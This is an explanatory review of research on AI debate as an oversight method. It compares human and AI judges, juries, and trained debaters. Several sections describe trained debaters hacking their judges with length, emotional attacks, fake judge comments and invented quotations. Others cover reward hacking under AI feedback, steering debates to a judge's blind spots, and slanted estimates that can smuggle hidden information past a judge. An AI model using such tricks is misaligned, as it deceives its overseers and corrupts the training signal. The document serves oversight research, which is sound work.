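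People made 507 of the judgments, and AI models made more than 75,000. Each person judged one question. They first said which general statement they believed, then chose a specific answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the debate or consultancy, they answered again. The researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong starting beliefs roughly equal and didn't tell the debaters what the judge believed.

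### What people learned from a debate

| Format | Starting belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Right | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | Wrong | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | Right | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Wrong | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |

After reading a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. A split this uneven would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = .028, corrected for the number of tests). Consultants changed more people's answers, but 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

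The comparison between the formats is weaker than it appears, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower and had more room to improve. Final accuracy differs by about nine points, a gap that would arise by chance about a quarter of the time in groups this small. The difference in how much accuracy changed, a gain of 16 points against a loss of 2.5, would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Even after a debate, people who started with a wrong belief chose the wrong answer slightly more than half the time.

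Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate. Debate raised it from 58 to 68, and people who were confident after the debate were more likely to be right. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the question in groups, 61% were right after the debate, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. Carro and colleagues take this result as a sign that the benefit carries over, and they may well be right.

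### Prior beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied a subject on which people hold much firmer opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether claims about it were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing sources the researchers supplied, and the judge could ask questions.

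| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups equally, by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues report that it helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points, but this figure compares mainstream judges who had a debate with those who had a consultant. About half of the difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges worse.

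A consultant strongly influences a judge who hears nobody else. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49% kept it. When they began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75% switched. Judges could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent. After consultancy, their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues scored confidence by average squared error, where lower is better and a judge who always says 50% gets 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

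In both studies, debate helped people and consultancy didn't, but the gain was more than twice as large in the 2026 study. Several differences could explain this. The later study used a stronger debater, and its judges knew less about the subject, so they had more to learn. "Starting out wrong" also means something different in each study. A sceptic about COVID-19 can easily be right about cloth masks, and before the debates the sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist is wrong about nearly everything that follows from that belief. The sceptics' results are therefore weak evidence about judges whose general view leads them to the wrong answer, and the supersonic case is a better test.

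### AI judges with and without a planted belief

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models. The first five in this table are commercial, and the last three are small open models. All the figures are for judges without a planted belief.

| Judge | Right before | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
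| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.40% | 62.80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.20% | 58.60% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.30% | 47.50% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are statistically significant at the usual threshold. Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly misses it (p = .068). Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell with a consultant, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate had no clear advantage for this judge.

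The AI judges started out far more accurate than the human judges, probably because their training data contained the facts. To get AI judges who started out wrong, the researchers had to plant beliefs, usually by instructing the model to believe one of the two general statements. Debate lowered Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% when the planted belief was false and raised it from 91% to 93% when the belief was true. Consultancy had the opposite effect, raising accuracy from 11% to 21% with a false belief and lowering it from 92% to 75% with a true one. Sonnet 4 seems to have tended to go along with a single adviser, but when it heard two, it sided with the one that agreed with its instructions.

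Other models responded differently. When they started with a planted false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20% and GPT-4o from 18% to 27%, but lowered GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%. GPT-5.2 lost the most of the commercial models, although it had gained the most from debate when no belief was planted.

The instructions told the AI judge to answer sincerely from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stays wrong may simply be giving more weight to the first instruction. The models could probably have answered correctly without an assigned perspective, whereas the people in the study were actually mistaken. These numbers therefore don't show that AI models are more stubborn than people.

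This may also explain a conflict with Rahman and colleagues, whose AI judges did better with a persona than without one. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 views of their human participants, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. A model given a persona with doubts about vaccines can still use its knowledge of a particular claim, whereas a planted belief that supersonic aircraft don't exist nearly determines the answer. Telling the debaters about the judge's persona made little difference, since judges were right 77.3% of the time when the debaters weren't told.

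### What the debaters must know that the judge does not

People probably gained from the debates because they learned new facts, such as that Concorde carried passengers. Judges in the hidden-text experiments gained for a similar reason. An AI judge that already knows about Concorde learns nothing from hearing it again, but is still exposed to three turns of skilled argument for the false answer.

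Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that the gap in ability between judge and debaters matters when no text is hidden from the judge. In that setting, with copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters, GPT-3.5 judged better with a debate than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 did about equally well either way. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged copies of itself. Debate may therefore work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still strong enough to follow them.

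Carro and colleagues suggest that their results fit this pattern, with Sonnet 4 too close to the debaters in ability and the small models too far below them. I find this only partly convincing. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4 both answered about 85% of the questions correctly before the debates, yet debate moved their accuracy in opposite directions, so the gap in ability between judge and debater can't be the whole explanation, at least on these questions.

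A better candidate comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a May 2026 study by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the three pairings that met both conditions, debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy, although a simpler prompt halved the gain in one of them. The score averages performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything does badly. In the other two pairings, debate made almost no difference. The critic led the judge by 0.7 points in one and trailed slightly in the other.

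The debater was the stronger model in all five pairings, and in all five it was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but only some of the pairings succeeded. The judges also differed in how much they checked for themselves. When the judge gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself in 82% of the reviewed consultancies but only 31% of the debates. In the debates, it apparently relied on the critic's account and summarised it. In the successful pairings, judges checked for themselves in at least 88% of the reviewed cases in both formats.

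Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so the study can't separate them. Still, the pairings suggest that it may matter a great deal whether the critic can choose its side. The critic in this study could agree with the solution, so its disagreement was already a sign that something was wrong. In the debates about supersonic flight and COVID-19, the researchers assigned the sides, and one debater always argued for the false answer. A judge who only collects testimony then hears one expert on each side and learns nothing. Such a judge needs a way to test what the debaters say, and a short exchange about nuclear fusion offers fewer ways than a computer program does.

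The debaters' own beliefs may matter too. In an earlier study by Carro and colleagues, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, four models debated 145 moral and other contested questions, and all four won more often when defending the view they had already expressed. If the same holds for facts, a debater who knows the truth has an advantage when defending it. That would help judges reach the truth when the debaters are well informed, but mislead them when both debaters share the same mistake. However, the result comes from a single AI judge, and another model that compared individual arguments rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

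### Which speaker the order favours

In the same study, when debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models. This is likely because the second speaker can answer everything the first has said and has the last word.

Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between debates where the sides took turns and debates where they spoke simultaneously. Both this result and the other study's can be right, because the other study counted wins instead of correct judgments. Suppose a judge picks the true side 80% of the time when it speaks second and 60% when it speaks first. If each side speaks second in half of the debates, the judge is right 70% of the time, the same as an unbiased judge with 70% accuracy in either position. Average accuracy therefore can't reveal such a bias. When Kenton and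 colleagues checked for it directly, they found that judges often preferred one position.

When debaters speak simultaneously, neither gets the last word, but the judge still has to read one speech before the other. The small open models in the 2026 study strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Without a planted belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Gemma therefore chose the first argument in 68% of debates when that argument was true and in 73% when it was false, so its verdicts contained no useful information about the answer. Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for either position.

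*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* also found an advantage for the first speaker. The favored position seems to depend on the format and the judge, so each judge has to be tested before use. Showing every debate in both orders exposes the bias, but with a judge like Gemma it only replaces a biased verdict with a random one.

### Votes and discussions

A majority vote can correct individual mistakes if the judges make them independently. Carro and colleagues tested whether real judges gain in this way.

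Of the methods the researchers tried with people, voting gave the most accurate final answers. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their answers as votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence, so that one person with a confidence of 90 outvotes two with a confidence of 40, raised the figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, the difference between weighted and simple voting was only two groups out of 72, which is weak evidence that weighting is better. Even with weighted votes, most groups whose majority started out wrong stayed wrong.

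Discussion did little to improve accuracy. In one experiment, people who had read a debate talked it over in an online chat for three to ten minutes, in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person joined a discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

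Voting did not reliably make panels of AI judges more accurate. The basic panels consisted of three or seven copies of Sonnet 4. Researchers planted a true belief in some copies and a false one in the rest, always with the narrowest possible majority. After a debate, the vote of three copies was right 95% of the time when most of them had the true belief and 12% when most had the false one, so the result mostly matched the belief planted in the majority. Using seven copies instead of three didn't help, because copies with the same belief tend to make the same mistakes.

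Confidence was also less useful for weighting answers. In the mixed chats, AI judges with a planted false belief reported an average confidence above 84 but gave the right answer less than a third of the time.

### When the judges who were right gave way

The researchers also let the panels of AI judges discuss the question after the debate. In a uniform panel, this discussion is an unusually even test of whether the truth is easier to defend, because every judge is the same model, has received its belief in the same way and gets the same three turns to speak. If the truth is easier to defend, minority judges should hold out more often when they are right than when they are wrong.

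Carro and colleagues found the reverse in uniform panels. This table gives the share of minority judges who changed their answer during the discussion:

| Panel | Minority judges with the true belief | Minority judges with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

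In the uniform three-judge panels, minority judges who were right had reported slightly more confidence than those who were wrong, but they changed their answers more often. Being outnumbered mattered most. Judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as judges in the majority, and about ten times as often when the panel had to reach a consensus.

The difference between right and wrong judges in uniform panels is not statistically significant after correction, so it is weak evidence that falsehood has an advantage. The wrong judges may also have followed their instructions more rigidly. But truth had no visible advantage where one might have been expected, since three-judge uniform panels were right 50.5% of the time before the discussion and 50.0% after it.

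This is a problem for the hope that equal conditions favour the truth, but it is a bigger problem for panels than for debates, because a debater faces one rival instead of a majority and the rules forbid giving in. Equal treatment protects the truth from some unfair disadvantages, such as fewer turns or a weaker advocate, but it doesn't give the correct side any extra arguments. Its advantage has to come from evidence that the judge can check, and copies of one model that have all read the same debate can't give each other any new evidence.

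Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted as wrong the 4% of panels that never agreed.

The mixed panels, whose judges came from a pool of five models, did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. At that size, mixed and uniform panels also differed in whether right or wrong judges tended to change their minds, and the difference is statistically solid. Different models may catch each other's mistakes, as advocates of juries hope. But the planted false beliefs were also weakest in the mixed panels, so the wrong judges may have changed their minds because they were never very committed. The judges also had different personas, so it is impossible to tell which kind of variety helped.

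## Training AI debaters to win, and how they exploit judges

Most of the AI debaters described so far were general-purpose models following instructions to argue. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had already proposed training models to debate by rewarding them for winning. Because the reward depends on the judge's verdict rather than the truth, training reinforces a trick if it wins more debates than a sound argument.

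Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's errors and biases instead of being right. It is a form of reward hacking, in which an AI system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, if a judge tends to believe longer arguments, debaters will learn to write longer ones.

### Debaters that learned from their own debates

An early attempt to train debaters, by Ansh Radhakrishnan in 2023, didn't make judges significantly more accurate. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael had more success a year later in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. They had first trained the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on verdicts from earlier studies. Without that training, it sided with a lone consultant 72%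 of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate from each speech and recorded the judge's final confidence in that side. Training then made the model more likely to produce the speech that led to higher confidence. The model never learned which answer was correct.

The trained debater beat its earlier version 82.5% of the time. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained debater argued than when two copies of the earlier version did. Training a consultant the same way made the judge believe the consultant more often but didn't make the judge more accurate.

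Arnesen and colleagues also tested how much of debate's advantage comes simply from hearing both sides:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points separating debate from a single consultant therefore require no exchange between the two sides. One-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, also produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-turn debates. These results are weak support for the idea that debate works because lies are easy to refute.

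Still, having an opponent seemed to affect what the models learned. By the end of training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant quoted about 70% fewer, though this drop was barely statistically significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. The debaters' success with the trained judge also correlated strongly (0.98) with their success with GPT-4o as the judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to please the trained judge in particular.

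### An Opponent that rejected everything

In the story debates, the researchers assigned the answers. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), the Proponent instead wrote its own solution to a competition mathematics problem. The Opponent criticised the solution, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether to accept it. One model, Qwen3-30B, learned both roles. In a longer version, the Proponent could reply to the criticism, and the Opponent then had the last word.

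For comparison, the researchers trained the model with a judge but no Opponent, and with an answer key instead of a judge. The Proponent's accuracy on new problems rose in all of these runs. With the weak judge, debate did better than the judge alone but worse than the answer key. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the methods produced similar results, probably because it already classified solutions as correct or incorrect almost perfectly.

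Meanwhile, the weak judge's verdicts in the longer debates got much worse. After about 50 training steps, it began rejecting more and more correct solutions. The Opponent had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then declared it wrong in its final turn, when the Proponent could no longer reply. The stronger judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

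The Proponent was able to keep improving while the judge got worse because the training method used relative rewards. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and the researchers compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. A correct solution still earns five times as much on average as a wrong one, so the model can learn to produce more correct solutions. If the judge accepted 90% of both, the model would collect far more reward but learn nothing about correctness.

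*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that accepting a wrong answer rewards bad reasoning, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A harsh judge may therefore be good enough for training, but its verdict would be of little use to someone who wants to know whether a particular solution is correct.

Wells and colleagues ran each version only once and spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison without an Opponent. The higher accuracy is therefore only an early sign that the method can work. The judge hacking is better established, since it appeared with both judges and the transcripts show how it happened. They attribute the hacking to rules that reward the Opponent only when the judge rejects the solution and that give the Opponent the last word. They suggest penalising criticisms that the Proponent can expose as spurious,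 or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether these changes would produce a sound game or just lead to subtler tricks.

### Debate compared with ordinary AI feedback

Developers often train a model on ratings from another model when they have no answer key, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared this method with debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems that were fairly hard for it. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and didn't change during training.

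In the debates, the model wrote a solution as the Proponent and criticised it as the Opponent. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the Proponent, it earned 0.75 and the Opponent earned 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
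|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. |
| The judge after a debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak. |
| The answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off. |

The gain in peak accuracy is small, about two percentage points, though it closes 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The difference in how accuracy changes after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so has trouble knowing when to stop training.

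Without an Opponent, the Proponent learned to add comments to its solutions that seemed to come from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

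The Proponent didn't develop the same tricks when it faced an Opponent, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The Opponent learned to point out steps that the solution had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

The reward affected the debaters' behavior more than their instructions did. One set of instructions called the Opponent an "honest broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but later it almost always attacked, like an Opponent instructed to attack. In another test, the researchers told the Proponent to give wrong answers. At first it did, and it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. After more training, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems as well as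 before. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because an instruction is easier to override than a harmful habit the model has already learned.

### Keeping the game balanced

Debate alone didn't reduce reward hacking. In early runs without a word limit, the Opponent wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, though an Opponent may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

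The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The Opponent began to invent quotations from the solution and falsely claim that the Proponent had misread the problem. Letting the Proponent reply made the judge more reliable, and the model became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. The debate didn't become more civil, though, because the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

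These experiments also help to explain why Wells and colleagues got a worse result. The Opponent had the last word in the Google DeepMind team's main debates too, so that alone can't have ruined the weak judge's verdicts. The word limits and the judge's ability to check the mathematics probably mattered. The models in the earlier study had also almost mastered their problems before training began, so they had less left to learn except persuasion.

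Other simple remedies failed. The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one than when the judge saw only one. Making the Proponent write short numbered steps lowered accuracy and made the hacking more severe.

### What the Opponent contributes

If debate works because the truth is easier to defend, an Opponent that knows the truth should be able to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this by using the answer key to train an Opponent. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suggest the judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too random, for the Opponent to learn from.

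The scoring also made this task harder because the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right number, so an Opponent that finds a mistake hasn't shown that the answer is wrong. The judge may have to solve the problem to find out, which is much harder than checking one step.

Researchers disagree about whether the Opponent has to keep learning. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping those that did best with the judge. Longer debates were harder to exploit. Improving both players worked about as well as improving only the Proponent against a fixed Opponent. In the Google DeepMind team's preliminary runs, by contrast, a fixed Opponent was no better than no Opponent.

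Different methods may explain the disagreement. As Wells and colleagues point out, choosing among many arguments can find only behaviour that the original model already produces fairly often, whereas training can gradually build new behaviour. A fixed Opponent might work until the Proponent learns a trick the Opponent can't answer.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* returns to the setting of the 2018 pixel experiment. When the judge was fixed, consultancy became less accurate as the players grew more capable, but debate did not. However, debate was barely better than averaging the judge's verdicts on randomly chosen parts of the image. The Opponent seems to have helped mainly by limiting reward hacking, rather than by providing the refutations that the complexity theory describes. When the researchers also trained the judges, debate was about as effective as consultancy.

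A brake is still useful, especially since tricks can spread from one problem to another. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the problems, the models that used the answer key did much worse on new problems. The models that learned from the judge kept more of their success there, probably because a weakness in the judge can be exploited on many questions, while a mathematical technique helps with only a few.

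### Errors that a debater can steer towards

Repeating a debate or adding judges can correct random errors, but systematic errors recur. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists several causes of systematic error in human judges, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

Such errors are a particular problem for recursive debates, which split a large question into smaller ones until the judge can decide one directly. Voudouris, Witte and Akata, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), show that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, according to Carro and colleagues. They propose juries of varied judges as a possible remedy.

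Even rare errors by a judge matter if a dishonest debater can choose which question the debate ends on. Suppose a judge always rules wrongly on 1% of small questions. If the debate ended on a random question, the judge would be wrong 1% of the time. But if the debater can build its argument in 100 ways, each ending on a different question, the chance that the judge gets at least one of these questions wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The debater can then choose a version that ends on a question the judge gets wrong.

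Now suppose three judges vote, each with a different 1% of questions that they always get wrong. If these blind spots are unrelated, two or more judges will share one on only about 0.03% of questions. The table shows how often the dishonest debater can find a question that produces a wrong verdict:

| Possible final questions | One judge, or three with the same blind spots | Three judges with unrelated blind spots |
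|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 26% |

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the dishonest debater knows the judges' blind spots and that its rival can't move the debate elsewhere. It also shows that a varied jury doesn't remove the problem, since a debater with enough ways to build an argument will eventually find a question on which two judges are wrong.

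Real judges' blind spots are seldom unrelated. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much voting reduces the variance of judges' errors. With *K* judges and an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the variance falls to

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

of its value for one judge. For three judges whose errors are unrelated, this is one-third. If the correlation is 0.9, it is 93%, and even a thousand judges can't bring it below 90%.

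The study also tried every jury of three from its five best AI judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest judges, though different models, made mostly the same mistakes. Choosing judges whose errors differ might help more, but that requires knowing where each judge goes wrong, which people using the system usually don't know.

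The jury experiments by Carro and colleagues fit this pattern, since larger panels of one model were no more accurate than smaller ones. But their debaters defended assigned answers and didn't search for the judges' weaknesses. A jury that does well on ordinary debates could still fail against a debater that has learned in training to find the jury's worst errors.

Changing the debate's rules may also help. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* reports that UK AISI's safety case sketch and Anthropic's research agenda both treat systematic human error as a weak point, and considers how to strengthen the protocol, which it describes as a partial remedy.

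### How persuasive AI already is

People can't count on being hard to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

These results give good reason to worry about human judges who hear only one AI system, and they suggest that a human opponent might not be much protection. They don't show that an AI system arguing for a falsehood would beat an equally capable one arguing for the truth. Greater persuasiveness makes the judge less accurate only if debaters improve more at defending falsehoods, and Khan and colleagues' debaters improved more at defending the truth. Persuading someone to donate also differs from persuading them that a claim is true, because a donor may already agree that the cause is good.

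A debater's reply helps only if the judge can recognise it as the better argument. In the longer mathematics debates, the same model played both Proponent and Opponent, and the Proponent could answer the Opponent's first criticism, yet the judge still came to reject correct solutions. Strong persuasion is therefore most dangerous when one side can use a trick that the other can't explain to the judge, or when the other side has no reason to object.

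### Winning honestly with a slant

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, by Rayne Holland, Liming Zhu and Jason Xue, describes a debate in which the Opponent might have no reason to object. The Proponent correctly claims that a bridge is unsafe, but it also secretly aims to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can choose true evidence that proves the bridge unsafe and also hints at poor maintenance. The Opponent gains nothing by discussing maintenance, because the judge will rule only on whether the bridge is safe.

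Holland and colleagues describe this with two objectives. The task objective, Φ, is the Proponent's chance of winning. The latent objective, Ψ, measures whatever else it is trying to achieve. It tries to make

Φ + λΨ

as large as possible while keeping its chance of winning above some acceptable level. The number λ says how much it values the hidden aim. If only one argument could win, the Proponent would have no freedom to pursue that aim. Usually many arguments can win, so it can pick the one that serves the hidden aim best.

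The calculation is for doubly-efficient debate, in which the Proponent states the probability of a "yes" at every step and a shared random number then decides the result. Ψ measures how much information the judge's record of the debate contains about some hidden yes-or-no fact outside the question. An honest Proponent reports its best estimates. A Proponent that slants its estimates adds a small amount, Δ, to each one if the hidden fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false.

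The judge can't detect very small changes, because people's answers vary too much. Shading is harmless to the Proponent's chances as long as

Δ < 1/(16*d*),

where *d* is 150 times the plan's sensitivity *K*, rounded up if necessary. When *K* is 1, the limit is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. A Proponent that thinks the chance is 75% could therefore report 75.04% or 74.96%. Against an honest Opponent, its chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the plan itself would give "yes". More sensitive plans leave less room, and when *K* is 10, the limit is ten times smaller.

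One such change reveals almost nothing, but many can add up. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time looks fair after ten tosses but not after a hundred thousand. Shading similarly changes how often "yes" appears in the record. Holland and colleagues prove that the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ² × *T*, where Δ is the amount of shading and *T* is the number of rounds, until it reaches a substantial share of the total. Under this bound, half as much shading needs four times as many rounds to guarantee the same amount of information. The proof assumes that every step has between a 1% and a 99% chance of "yes" and that the hidden fact is uncertain at the start.

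Under this formula, shading appears to pass on information slowly. With Δ at 1/2,400, Δ² × *T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds, and in a thousand-round debate it is less than 0.0002. The proof leaves out a constant factor, so these figures show only the rough scale, but this leak looks minor except in extremely long debates.

Choosing which truths to state can reveal much more. In another of their examples, a program has to find any marked entry in a list, and one half of the list has three times as many marked entries as the other. If the program searches at random, its answer comes from the fuller half 75% of the time. If each half was equally likely beforehand to be the fuller one, a single answer gives about 0.19 bits of information about which half it is. A program that knows which half is fuller could reveal even more by searching that half first, and all its answers would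 still be correct.

### Checking for a persistent slant

Holland and colleagues propose letting the Opponent challenge a pattern of estimates as well as a single one. The judge averages the differences between the Proponent's probabilities and those that people's answers support over the last *W* rounds. Random errors mostly cancel out, but errors in the same direction don't. A longer window lets the judge detect a smaller slant.

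In the theorem, the check catches shading of at least 1/(*d*√*W*). This threshold is below the previously harmless limit of 1/(16*d*) only if the window is longer than 256 rounds. With *K* at 1 and a window of 10,000 rounds, the threshold is 1/15,000, or about 0.007 percentage points. A Proponent that shades its estimates by at least this much wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest one with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

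Checking a longer window takes the judge more work, and smaller slants can still go undetected. The check also detects only errors that lean the same way on average. A Proponent could raise some estimates and lower others in a secret pattern, keeping the average error close to zero. An ordinary judge would probably notice nothing, but an accomplice who knew the pattern could read a message from the record. Holland and colleagues therefore claim only that the check limits the kind of shading they studied, not that it keeps the hidden fact secret.

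The check doesn't address the choice of evidence either. In the bridge debate, the Proponent could give an accurate probability for every piece of evidence about maintenance, and the average error would be zero.
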